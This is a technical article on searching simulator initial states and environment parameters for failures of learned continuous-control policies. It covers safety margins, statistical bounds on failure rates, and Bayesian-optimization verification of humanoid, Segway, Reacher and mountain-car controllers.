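# Searching initial states and environment parameters for failures of continuous-control policies

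## What is searched, what counts as a failure, and how cost is counted

A continuous-control policy is a program, usually a trained neural network, that reads sensor values many times a second and outputs continuous commands such as joint torques or a steering angle. Engineers test these policies mostly in simulators, because a falling robot or a crashing car is expensive and sometimes dangerous. The usual test runs the policy from random starting situations and counts the failures. A policy that rarely fails can pass thousands of these runs, so researchers have built methods that search directly for situations where it fails. The value of such a method depends on how many simulated runs it needs and whether the failures it finds could happen in real operation.

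### A humanoid that has to stay standing

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested policies for a humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom in the physics simulator MuJoCo. At each time step, the policy receives 67 numbers describing joint angles, joint velocities and the positions of various joints, and it outputs commands for the joints. The simulator then computes where the body is one step later. An episode, which is one run from start to finish, lasts at most 1,000 steps and stops early if the head drops below 0.7 m, which counts as a fall. The basic unit of cost is a simulator call, which is one full episode of the policy from a chosen start.

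After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median policy in that study fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Someone who ran 10,000 random tests on it would have had roughly a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

The configuration is the list of numbers the tester sets before an episode begins. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests a MuJoCo humanoid, and its configuration is the body's initial joint state, which consists of 47 numbers, each within 0.03 of its value in a reference pose. The humanoid passes if it stays upright for 300 steps. A humanoid that falls at step 500 would therefore pass under this limit but fail under the 1,000-step limit, so failure counts from two humanoid experiments are hard to compare without the episode lengths.

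### Initial state, physical parameters, disturbances

The initial state covers joint angles and velocities at the first step. Physical parameters, such as floor friction, body mass and motor strength, each keep one value for the whole episode. Disturbances, such as pushes to the body or small sensor errors, change during the episode. If the tester picks a separate value for every time step, disturbances produce by far the longest configurations, as a count for the humanoid shows.

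| What the tester chooses | Numbers in the configuration |
|---|---|
| Friction, mass and motor strength | 3 |
| Initial joint state, as in Xu and colleagues | 47 |
| A push with two horizontal components at each of 1,000 steps | 2,000 |
| An error on each of 67 sensor values at each of 1,000 steps | 67,000 |
| The same push, held constant over ten equal intervals | 20 |

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that the space of disturbance sequences grows exponentially with episode length. Even if each step allowed only a push left or right, an episode of 1,000 steps would have 2^1000 possible sequences.

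The standard remedy, shown in the table's last row, is to choose the disturbance at a few control points and hold it constant or interpolate between them. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that search simulated control systems for violations, works this way. In one of its models, the tester controls the throttle and brake of the first of five cars for 100 seconds. Setting both signals at every 0.01-second sample step would require 20,000 numbers. The competition's fixed input format allows 20 constant segments per signal, which reduces the total to 40 numbers.

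The choice of control points can change how hard it is to find a failure. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes an automatic gearbox that must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When entrants could choose their own input format, random testing found a violation in one trial out of ten. Under the fixed format, where throttle and brake change at most every five seconds, it found one in all ten trials, after about 20 simulations on average. Coarse control points can also make some failures impossible to find. For example, a humanoid search that holds each push for 100 steps cannot find a fall that only a five-step jolt would cause.

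### The operating distribution

Some starting poses are common in use and others almost never occur. The operating distribution is the probability distribution of configurations that the policy is expected to encounter, and random testing samples from it.

Uesato and colleagues built their set of initial states from the behaviour of a second, separately trained policy. They recorded 100,000 of its episodes, discarded those that ended in a fall, ignored the first ten seconds of the rest, and sampled states from what remained. This gave them about 60 million standing poses from which a policy had stayed up, so some controller could have avoided any failure found from these poses. The poses still come from a simulated body under a simulated controller, though, and a physical robot may get into different ones. A box around a reference pose is simpler to set up, but it doesn't show which poses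 inside it are common.

### The safety margin

A fall is a yes-or-no event, but some episodes come closer to one than others. The safety margin turns an episode into a number that is positive when the requirement holds and negative when the episode violates it. The literature often calls this number robustness. For the humanoid, with $h_t$ the head height in metres at step $t$, a natural margin is

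$$\rho = \min_t\,(h_t - 0.7).$$

If the head's lowest height is 0.82 m, the margin is +0.12. This simulator stops the episode once the head drops below 0.7 m, so every fall scores just below zero. The margin therefore ranks near misses well but hardly distinguishes one fall from another.

Requirements usually have more than one part. Testers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. A short set of rules turns such a statement into a margin. "Always" takes the minimum margin over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the minimum of its parts' margins, because the statement fails if any part fails, and "or" takes the maximum, because satisfying one part is enough.

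Suppose the humanoid must keep its head above 0.7 m and stay within 0.5 m of where it started. In one episode, the head's lowest point is 0.82 m and the body drifts at most 0.45 m. The margins are +0.12 and +0.05, and the score for the whole requirement is the smaller one, +0.05. In another episode, the head's lowest point is 0.95 m but the body drifts 0.62 m. The margins are +0.25 and −0.12, so the episode fails with a score of −0.12. If the two conditions were joined by "or" instead of "and", the score would be the larger margin, and this episode would pass with +0.25.

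Both parts of that example are in metres, but a combined margin can be misleading when the units differ. Suppose motor torque must also stay below 100 newton-metres, and the peak torque in an episode is 40. The torque margin is 60, so the minimum is still +0.05, and rising torque won't change it until the torque is within 0.05 newton-metres of its limit. Until then, a search guided by the combined margin would get no information about torque. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem and illustrate it with engine revolutions and vehicle speed. Rescaling each quantity helps, but Corso and colleagues note that it requires knowing each quantity's range, which the tester may not know in advance. They also warn that the margin can be non-smooth, because the minimum switches abruptly between parts of the requirement or between time steps. This causes difficulty for gradient-based methods.

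A margin helps a search identify starting poses that nearly caused a failure. With only pass/fail outcomes, 109,999 of 110,000 humanoid episodes return the same value, so the search can't distinguish near-failures from safe episodes. Uesato and colleagues still used the binary outcome because they wanted a method that did not depend on a graded signal. They used data from weaker policies because, with binary outcomes, standard rare-event techniques would need far more than 300,000 episodes to collect enough falls to learn from.

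A margin can guide a search only if it shrinks as the search nears a failure, and it may not. A policy that bends its knees to absorb a bad start could lower the head to 0.75 m and stay stable. From another start, the head might stay at 1.3 m in every neighbouring configuration except the one where a foot slips. A search guided by minimum head height would move towards the knee-bending and away from the slip.

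### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the probability of failure

Here $x$ is a configuration, $f(x)$ is the episode it produces, $\psi$ is the set of episodes that meet the requirement, and $p(x)$ is the operating distribution. Corso and colleagues use this notation, with $x$ as a sequence of disturbances, to distinguish three goals.

Falsification looks for any violation at all:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

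The configuration it finds is a counterexample. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the counterexample that the operating distribution makes most probable:

$$\arg\max_x\; p(x) \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often the policy fails in use, which is the average, over the operating distribution, of an indicator that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

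$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right].$$

In a toy case, a policy starts in one of four poses, which occur with probabilities 0.9, 0.0989, 0.001 and 0.0001, and it falls from the last two. Falsification succeeds if it finds either of those two. Most-likely failure analysis must return the more likely one, which has probability 0.001. The failure probability is the sum of the two, 0.0011.

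Falsification does not use $p(x)$, so a counterexample can be a pose that will never occur in operation. The other two goals need $p(x)$, and their results are only as accurate as the tester's model of real operation. Searches for the most likely failure usually include $p(x)$ in the score they optimise.

Falsification is attractive because it can stop early. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that the search need not be exhaustive, since one initial state that leads to a violation is enough. A search that finds no violation is much less conclusive. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the same methods lists as an open problem how confident a tester can be that a system is safe after a search finds no failures.

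### Randomness the tester does not control

The formulas above treat an episode as fully determined by its configuration. Many simulators add randomness of their own, and some policies choose their actions partly at random. Uesato and colleagues therefore write the outcome as $C = c(x, Z)$, where $C$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester sets $x$. The term $Z$ collects all the randomness from the policy and the environment that the tester can neither set nor observe. A configuration then has a probability of failing,

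$$f_*(x) = \mathbb{P}\left(c(x, Z) = 1\right),$$

and the overall failure probability averages over both $x$ and $Z$. A learned approximation of $f_*$ is what the field calls a failure predictor.

A humanoid that falls one time in five from a given starting pose will pass three runs in a row with probability 0.51, so a single pass does not show that the pose is safe. A counterexample seen once may also not reappear on a second run. Uesato and colleagues state as a proposition that, if $f_*$ were known exactly, the quickest way to find a first failure would be to run the single worst configuration repeatedly until the policy failed.

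Whether a variable belongs to $x$ or $Z$ is partly the tester's choice. Sensor noise belongs to $Z$ if the simulator samples it, and to $x$ if the tester sets every value. The Stanford AI Lab describes an intermediate case in which researchers found failures of an aircraft collision avoidance system by controlling only the seed of the simulator's random number generator, without any access to the simulator's state.

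### Calls to the first failure, failures per budget, hours

Studies of falsification commonly report the number of simulator calls until the first failure. For random testing, this is about 1/p on average, where p is the failure probability. Uesato and colleagues report medians over five humanoid policies of 110,000 episodes for random testing and 33 for a search guided by a learned failure predictor. Their headline figure, a 3,100-fold reduction, comes from this comparison.

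The speed-up is smaller when measured in time rather than episodes. Random testing took 77 hours, while the guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, making it 61 times faster overall. Each guided episode took about 11 seconds, compared with 2.5 for random testing, presumably because the method scored 10,000 candidate poses before running one. The count of 33 episodes also excludes the last 200,000 episodes of the policy's own training, which the predictor learned from. The team that trained the policy already has those records, but an outside tester who receives only the finished policy does not.

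Averages over trials can also mislead when they leave out trials that found no violation. In ARCH-COMP, each tool gets ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial, and Khandait and colleagues compute the mean number of simulations from the successful trials alone. For the gearbox requirement with the free input format, random testing has a mean of 923, but only one trial succeeded. If the other nine each ran to the limit, it took 14,423 simulations to find that one violation. The mean is informative only alongside the success rate, which the competition report also gives.

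Other studies fix the budget and count the failures found within it. This suits a developer who wants to find many weaknesses to repair, but it requires a definition of what counts as a separate failure. Otherwise, a search that starts from known failures can score well by replaying them or changing them slightly. Xu and colleagues count only new failures, and also group the recorded episodes by behaviour to see how many distinct kinds of failure each method found. The method that finds its first failure fastest may find few kinds if it keeps returning to similar failures.

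For failure probability estimation, the relevant measure is the number of episodes needed for a reliable estimate, rather than the number of failures found. Uesato and colleagues required the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true value with 95% confidence.

What a budget covers also varies, even within one competition. With one of its two search algorithms, the toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo used 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together, while other tools had 1,500 for each requirement. Another entrant, GLLMPro, asks a large language model to propose inputs and counts only the proposals it simulates, so its total excludes the language model's running time.

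Such omissions matter less when the simulator is slow. Xu and colleagues cite runs that last tens of seconds, and at that speed the number of simulator calls is a reasonable proxy for total time. With a fast simulator, the search's own computation can take most of the time. For Ψ-TaLiRo's other algorithm, which fits statistical models during the search, simulation took between 39% and 96% of the total time, depending on the requirement. Wall-clock time would include both simulation and search computation, but ARCH-COMP makes reporting it optional, and the entrants ran their experiments on different machines.

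## What theory says about the number of simulations needed

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ on a configuration drawn at random from the operating distribution. Let $E$ be the average number of random tests up to and including the first failure. The tester always runs one test, and with probability $1-p$ it passes and the tester is back where they began. So

$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E = \frac{1}{p}.$$

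The actual number varies widely around this average. The chance that $n$ tests in a row all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. After $1/p$ tests, the tester still has a 37% chance of having seen no failure. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For the humanoid policy that fell once in 110,000 episodes, this comes to about 330,000 episodes, which Uesato and colleagues point out is more than the policy's whole training run. Run one after another at 2.5 seconds each, the episodes would take more than nine days. They also state in their appendix that $2/p$ tests leave a chance of over 50% of seeing no failure. That looks like a mistake, because the limit formula beside it gives $e^{-2}$, about 14%.

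The same arithmetic makes physical testing impractical. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident cancels the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident.

Estimating $p$ takes more episodes than finding one failure. With $n$ episodes, the relative standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so a 10% relative standard error requires about $100/p$ episodes, or 11 million for the humanoid.

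### What a test without failures rules out

The calculation also works in reverse. If $n$ independent tests all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is the value of $p$ at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) applies this formula to robot trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

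Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026), in *SafeMind*, tested a controller for four-legged robots under a 50-newton push, a sudden loss of floor friction, a 300-millisecond loss of perception and a 10 cm drop. They ran 200 episodes of each and report no failures. This puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate for each kind of stress.

The result supports the comparison with other controllers, which failed in 3–8% of episodes under the same conditions. A controller that fails 3% of the time would have a 0.2% chance of completing 200 episodes without failing. But the test is very unlikely to detect rare failures. A controller as reliable as the humanoid policy would pass all 200 episodes 99.8% of the time, so the test could hardly distinguish it from one that never fails. Finding zero failures also depends on how failure is defined. In the same stress tests, the robot violated at least one safety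 constraint in 1.1–2.4% of time steps.

When some tests fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound replaces the simple formula. With $k$ failures in $n$ tests, $p_{\max}$ is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with probability $\delta$, where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. One failure in 200 episodes, instead of none, raises the 95% bound from 1.5% to about 2.35%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating learned policies under added noise, qualifies a policy for deployment only if $p_{\max}$ is no higher than a rate set in advance. For a maximum failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence, the policy needs 45 episodes without a failure, or 77 with one.

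These bounds assume independent tests. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation, so 50 trials carry less information than 50 independent ones would. Reusing random seeds has the same effect in a simulator. The bounds also assume that configurations are drawn from the operating distribution. If a search picks 200 configurations and all of them pass, the 1.5% figure doesn't apply, because the search may have stayed in a harmless region.

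### The most a search can save

The result of Uesato and colleagues on the best possible search, which is to keep running the configuration most likely to fail, leads to a limit on how far any search can beat random testing. They leave the proof to the reader, but it is short. Let $M$ be the highest failure probability of any single configuration. Whatever a search has seen so far, its next run fails with probability at most $M$, so the chance that its first $n$ runs all pass is at least $(1-M)^n$. The expected number of runs is the sum of these chances over all $n$ from zero upwards, which gives

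$$E_{\text{search}} \ge \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}(1-M)^n = \frac{1}{M}.$$

Running the worst configuration again and again achieves exactly $1/M$. Random testing needs $1/p$ runs, so the largest possible speed-up is

$$\frac{1/p}{1/M} = \frac{M}{p} \le \frac{1}{p}.$$

For the humanoid, a search can reduce the number of episodes needed to find a fall by at most 110,000-fold if some pose always causes a fall, and by at most 22,000-fold if the worst pose causes a fall only one time in five. Uesato and colleagues achieved a 3,100-fold reduction, well short of either limit. Their search took 33 episodes on average, so the poses it chose caused a fall about 3% of the time. On their car-racing task, random testing took 1,000 episodes and the search took 5, which is close to a 200-fold reduction, against a maximum of 1,000-fold.

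A search gets near the ceiling only if it starts with information about where the policy fails. Suppose a policy has 110,000 equally likely starting poses and always falls from exactly one of them, but nothing indicates which one. The best search tries poses without repeating any until the policy falls, which takes about 55,000 runs on average. Random testing sometimes repeats a pose and takes 110,000 runs on average, so no search can beat it by more than a factor of two in this case.

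Larger gains require information about where failures lie. One source is records from the policy's training. Another is the safety margin. If it changes gradually from one configuration to the next, each run also provides information about nearby, unsimulated configurations.

### Predicting the margin where nobody has simulated

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses this gradual change. It treats the unknown margins at all configurations as random quantities, any finite set of which follows a joint normal distribution. The tester chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets how closely the margins at $x$ and $x'$ go together. A common choice for a single searched number is

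$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the typical size of the margin and $\ell$ is the length scale, the distance over which the margin changes noticeably.

After $n$ runs, the tester has a list of measured margins $y_n$. Let $K_n$ be the table of kernel values between every pair of configurations already run, $k_n(x)$ the row of kernel values between a new configuration $x$ and each of those, $I$ the identity matrix and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in a measured margin. The model's prediction at $x$ and its uncertainty are

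$$m_n(x) = k_n(x)\,(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, y_n,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)\,(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, k_n(x)^\top.$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured margins, and nearby runs usually get the most weight. The uncertainty starts at $s^2$ and shrinks near configurations the tester has already run. It depends on where those runs were, not on their results.

Bayesian optimization fits such a model after each run and uses it to choose the next one. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, build on the lower-confidence-bound rule:

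$$x_n = \arg\min_x \; m_{n-1}(x) - \beta_n^{1/2}\,\sigma_{n-1}(x).$$

The expression to the right of "arg min" is a pessimistic estimate of the margin, and $\beta_n^{1/2}$ sets how pessimistic it is. The estimate is low where the model predicts a small margin or is very uncertain, so the rule divides its runs between regions with small predicted margins and unexplored regions.

Suppose a tester varies only the humanoid's initial lean, from 20° backward (−20°) to 20° forward. The tester sets $s = 0.3$ m, $\ell = 10°$ and $\beta_n^{1/2} = 2$, and the simulator adds no noise. Two runs gave margins of +0.30 m at −10° and +0.10 m at +10°. The formulas give the following values in metres, rounded to two decimals.

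| Initial lean | Predicted margin | Uncertainty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| −10° (already run) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0° | 0.21 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| +10° (already run) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| +20° | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.44 |

The rule selects +20°, where the predicted margin is small and the uncertainty is large. Suppose the humanoid recovers there with a margin of +0.15. After the update, the lowest bound is −0.29, at −20°. The tester runs that lean next, even though the nearest run so far had the best margin. If the humanoid falls, the tester has a counterexample after four runs.

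### When a system counts as verified

The same lower bound can justify stopping the search without having found a failure. If the bound is positive everywhere, the model rules out a violation. Ghosh and colleagues prove under what conditions this reasoning is sound.

The margin for a combined requirement such as "stay upright and stay near the start" is the minimum of the margins for its parts. It has a kink wherever the minimum switches from one part to the other, and a smooth Gaussian process fits such kinks badly. The method therefore fits a separate Gaussian process to each part, computes a lower bound $l_i(x)$ for part $i$, and combines the bounds with the same minima and maxima that define the requirement. Because minima and maxima never fall when their inputs rise, the result is a valid lower bound on the whole margin.

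The theorem has two main assumptions. Each part's margin must have a norm of at most $B_i$, where the norm is a number that grows with the size of a function and with how sharply it varies compared with the kernel. The noise must also have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Ghosh and colleagues then set

$$\beta_n^{1/2} = \sum_i B_i + 4\sigma\sqrt{1 + \ln(1/\delta) + \sum_i I_i},$$

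where $I_i$ measures how much information the runs so far carry about part $i$. If the lowest combined bound over all configurations is above zero, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every configuration in the searched range has a positive margin, and the system counts as verified.

The proof shows that, with this choice of $\beta_n$, the true margins stay inside the model's bounds at all configurations and steps simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. The selection rule always selects the configuration with the lowest bound, so if that bound is positive, the bounds at all other configurations are positive too.

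The lean example has no noise, so the multiplier is $B$, and choosing a multiplier of 2 means assuming $B = 2$. Five runs spaced 10° apart, each with a margin of +0.20, would then verify the whole 40° range, because the lower bound between them stays above +0.09. If the runs were 20° apart, the lower bound would drop to −0.14 halfway between them, and the tester would need more runs.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the search eventually comes as close to the worst margin as the tester wants. For a requirement with one part, the worst margin found is within $\varepsilon$ of the true worst after $n^*$ runs, where

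$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\,\gamma_{n^*}} = \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}$$

and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ runs could carry. If the worst margin found by then is above $\varepsilon$, the system is again verified. The count is very cautious. Take margins scaled so that $s = 1$, with $\sigma = 0.1$, $B = 2$ and both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ at 0.05. The formula then calls for more than 14,000 runs, even with $\gamma$ held at its value after a single run. In practice a tester would rely on the lower-bound check, which can succeed much earlier.

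### Falls and contacts against the assumptions

A finite norm requires the margin to vary smoothly with the configuration. Ghosh and colleagues argue that each part of the margin is typically a smooth function of the trajectory, the path of the system's state through an episode, and therefore of the configuration. This follows only if the trajectory changes smoothly with the configuration, which it often doesn't for a robot with feet. A tiny change in lean can make a foot slip instead of grip, which changes the rest of the episode. Fitting a separate model to each part doesn't help, because the jump occurs within a single part, the head height.

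Suppose such a jump takes the margin from +0.6 at one lean to just below zero at a lean 1° further on. With the kernel from the lean example, the smallest $B$ that fits both results is about 20. If the two leans are only 0.1° apart, it is about 200. A true jump has no finite $B$, so the theorem does not apply. A simulator that models contact as slightly springy may turn the jump into a steep slope, which makes $B$ finite but very large. The model's bounds widen in proportion to $B$, so at $B = 20$ they would be ten times as wide as in the lean example.

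Zhang and colleagues have the same problem with a different kind of safety proof. Their guarantees for the four-legged robots hold while the pattern of ground contact stays the same. When feet land or lift off, the researchers rely on conservative margins, fast replanning and low-level stabilisation, which they say is not a complete proof.

Even for a smooth margin, the tester has to know $B$ in advance, and simulation can only show that a proposed value is too small. The first three runs in the lean example show that $B$ is at least 1.1. They can't rule out 5 or 50, because the margin might vary sharply between the tested points.

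The guarantee also requires a kernel fixed beforehand, but testers usually re-estimate the kernel's parameters after every run. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (Akella, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) keeps the kernel fixed because the convergence result it uses requires this. The dangerous error is setting the length scale too long. For example, if the humanoid falls only from leans between 4° and 6°, five runs at 10° spacing will all miss the failures, and a model with a 10° length scale will classify the range as safe.

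When the simulator or the policy is random, the Gaussian process models the average margin at each configuration, so the theorem verifies only that average. For example, a humanoid that falls one time in five from some pose, and otherwise keeps a margin of +0.4, has an average margin of about +0.32, and the theorem could count that pose as verified. The probability $1-\delta$ describes how likely the model's bounds are to hold, not how often the policy succeeds.

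The tester must also find the configuration where the lower bound is lowest, which is itself an optimisation problem. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using DIRECT, a gradient-free optimiser, or gradient descent from many random starting points. If the optimiser misses the lowest point, the check can succeed when it shouldn't.

### More searched numbers, weaker guarantees

In the lean example, five runs covered one searched number. A grid with five values per number takes 25 runs for two numbers and 15,625 for six. For the 47 joint values of the humanoid in *DreamTest*, it takes about $7 \times 10^{32}$. These counts underestimate the runs needed, because the middle of a grid cell lies further from its corners as numbers are added. Fewer runs are enough if the range of each number is narrow compared with the length scale, or if most of the numbers hardly affect the margin, but the tester would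 have to know that beforehand.

In the theorem, extra search variables affect $n^*$ through the information terms. When the margin can vary in more directions, new runs keep adding information for longer, so the model's bounds stay wide and $n^*$ grows. The computation also grows, and with 15,625 runs the table $K_n$ has 244 million entries. Akella and colleagues describe Bayesian optimization as a method for problems that typically have few search variables.

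Ghosh and colleagues mention random embedding as a remedy. It searches over a few numbers and maps them into the full configuration space. This makes the model easier to fit, but a positive lower bound then holds only for the configurations the mapping can reach.

Added dimensions hinder falsification less, because a counterexample is valid even if the model used to find it is poor. Ghosh and colleagues found counterexamples in a problem with 100 search variables, which is too many for a grid search.

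The bound from random testing does not depend on the number of dimensions. If 330,000 random tests pass, the failure probability is below about 1 in 110,000 with 95% confidence, whether the configuration has one number or 67,000. The bound does not assume smoothness or require a kernel. However, it allows for failures in configurations that are rare under the operating distribution, while the Gaussian-process theorem covers every configuration in the range.

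### From the simulator to the robot

Ghosh and colleagues' theorem applies to the simulator, so a verified policy can still fall if the real floor has less grip than the simulated one. Akella and colleagues add a condition under which a simulated result carries over to the physical system, for requirements of the form "always" or "eventually".

The condition uses the gap between the simulated and the real trajectory. Suppose that, for every configuration, this gap stays within $\varepsilon$ throughout the episode with probability at least $1-\lambda$. Suppose also that a gap of $\varepsilon$ can change the margin by at most $L\varepsilon$. Let $h^*$ be the smallest margin of any configuration in the simulator. If

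$$h^* \ge L\varepsilon,$$

then the real system meets the requirement with probability at least $1-\lambda$ in every configuration. The simulated margin is never below $L\varepsilon$, so losing up to $L\varepsilon$ of it still leaves the real margin at zero or above.

Akella and colleagues applied this to a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot, which had to keep its tilt below 0.7 radians while driving to two goals in turn. Five numbers defined a configuration, giving the grid positions of the two goals and the time of the switch between them. Bayesian optimization converged to a worst simulated margin of 0.225 radians after about 125 of its 300 runs. From 300 pairs of simulated and real runs, they estimated that the simulated and real tilts differed by at most 0.125 radians at least 95% of the time. Here $L = 1$, and 0.225 exceeds 0.125, so the theorem gives a success probability of at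 least 95%.

Both inputs are less certain than the theorem requires. The search levelled off at $h^*$, which Akella and colleagues assume is the true minimum. The 95% is estimated from a sample and has no error bar. If exactly 15 of the 300 pairs had exceeded the gap, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true rate would be about 7.6%, which would lower the guarantee to about 92%. The pairs would also have to represent every configuration, including those where the simulator is least accurate.

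The condition would be much harder to meet for a walking robot. After a small difference in contact, the simulated humanoid may catch itself while the real one falls, leaving their heads most of a metre apart in height. With a worst simulated margin of 0.12 m, the theorem could guarantee 95% success only if the real and simulated head heights stayed within 0.12 m of each other in at least 95% of episodes from every starting configuration.

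## Simulation experiments with Bayesian optimization

A tester who only wants to find a failure can use a Gaussian process even when the verification theorem's assumptions don't hold, but a poor model wastes simulator calls. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes Bayesian optimization as the dominant method among those that learn a model of the margin and use it to choose each test. The main experiments on learned policies date from 2018 to 2024 and use small benchmark tasks.

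### The loop

The tester first runs a few configurations, usually chosen at random, and fits the model to their safety margins. The tester then picks the next configuration using an acquisition function, a score computed from the model's prediction and uncertainty. The simulator runs one episode from that configuration, and the tester adds the measured margin to the data and refits the model. This loop normally repeats until the budget runs out, and the result is the configuration with the lowest measured margin.

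Ghosh and colleagues use the lower bound from the previous section as their acquisition function. A common alternative is expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \rho_{\min} - \rho(x)\right)\right].$$

Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the lowest margin so far, and the average is over the model's predicted distribution of the margin $\rho(x)$ at $x$. In the leaning-humanoid example, the lowest margin after two runs was 0.10 m. The expected improvement is about 0.13 m at +20°, 0.06 m at −20° and 0.03 m at 0°, so this rule also selects +20° for the next run. A third option, entropy search, selects the run that should most reduce the model's uncertainty about where the lowest margin lies.

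### One model for each part of the requirement

Many safety requirements are conditional. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that must fly below 3 m whenever its battery is below 30%. In other words, the battery must be at least 30% or the height must be below 3 m, so the margin is the larger of two quantities and has a kink where they cross. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still gives the non-smooth margin as a reason falsification tools favour derivative-free methods.

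The separate models described in the previous section avoid such kinks. Ghosh and colleagues first tested them on a function with no robot or policy behind it. The task was to find the lowest value of

$$\max(\sin w + 0.65,\ \cos w + 0.65), \qquad 0 < w < 10.$$

The lowest value is about −0.057, at $w \approx 3.93$, where the two curves cross. The function is negative only between about 3.85 and 4.00, which is 1.6% of the range. At the crossing, its slope jumps from −0.71 to +0.71. A smooth model rounds off the point of this V, and if it overestimates the values there by 0.06, it predicts no failure.

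Each of the 15 repeats of the search started with five random samples and ran for 50 rounds. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, the search settled on the lowest point after about five rounds in all 15 repeats. With a single model of the maximum of the two, it took more than 35 rounds and did not converge in five repeats. In one failed case, the search settled on a point where the function is positive, because the true curve lay outside the model's 95% band.

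Counting the starting samples, the separate models needed about ten evaluations and the single model needed more than 40. Ghosh and colleagues did not include random testing here, but by calculation it would hit the negative interval within 55 evaluations in about 58% of repeats. The single model converged in 67%. On this function, the single model of the whole margin was therefore little better than picking points at random.

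Separate models also use more information from each run. They are fitted to both $\sin w$ and $\cos w$ from one evaluation, while the single model is fitted only to the larger of the two. This requires fitting another model but no further simulator calls. Sine and cosine are ideal for the method because they are smooth, unlike the head height of a robot whose foot may slip.

### A reaching arm and a car in a valley

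Ghosh and colleagues then tested learned policies in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. In Reacher, a two-dimensional arm must reach a target. The policy had been trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The search varied six numbers: the target's two coordinates, two offsets to the arm's state and two to its velocity. An episode counted as safe if the arm reached the target or did not rotate unnecessarily.

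Ghosh and colleagues compared separate models, a single model and random testing, giving each 200 simulator calls and repeating the comparison ten times. Separate models consistently yielded the most counterexamples. Their worst margin averaged −0.1283, compared with −0.1212 for the single model.

Random testing found no failures within 200 calls in three of the ten repeats, which suggests a failure probability of roughly 0.6% per call and an average of about 170 calls to the first failure. With only ten repeats, that average could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 470 calls. Even a method that always found a failure on its first call would therefore reduce the average by a factor of a few hundred at most.

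The number of counterexamples is a less reliable measure. With separate models, the worst margin had a standard deviation of only 0.0006 over the ten repeats, so every search ended at almost the same value. The lower-bound rule moves towards the lowest margin and then keeps sampling near it, so many of its counterexamples may be slight variations of one failure, whereas random testing spreads its calls over the whole range.

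The mountain-car task was harder for the single model. A car starts in a valley and must climb the hill on the right. The search varied the car's initial position and velocity, the goal's position, the maximum speed and the maximum engine power. A run counted as safe if the car reached the goal quickly, or if it stayed near its start and kept its velocity within a bound. Ghosh and colleagues tested one policy trained with PPO and another trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), again with 200 calls and ten repeats.

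For both policies, separate models found far more counterexamples than the single model or random testing. For the PPO policy, the single model found fewer than random testing. Ghosh and colleagues explain that this model was so far from the true margin that its choices were worse than random. For the DDPG policy, the single model did about as well as random testing.

For the PPO policy, the worst margin averaged −0.5435 with separate models and −0.3902 with the single model. The paper prints −0.04379 for random testing, but this is probably a misprint for −0.4379, because the paper cites these averages as further evidence that random testing beat the single model. If so, the worst failure from separate models was about 1.2 times as severe as the worst from random testing, rather than 12 times.

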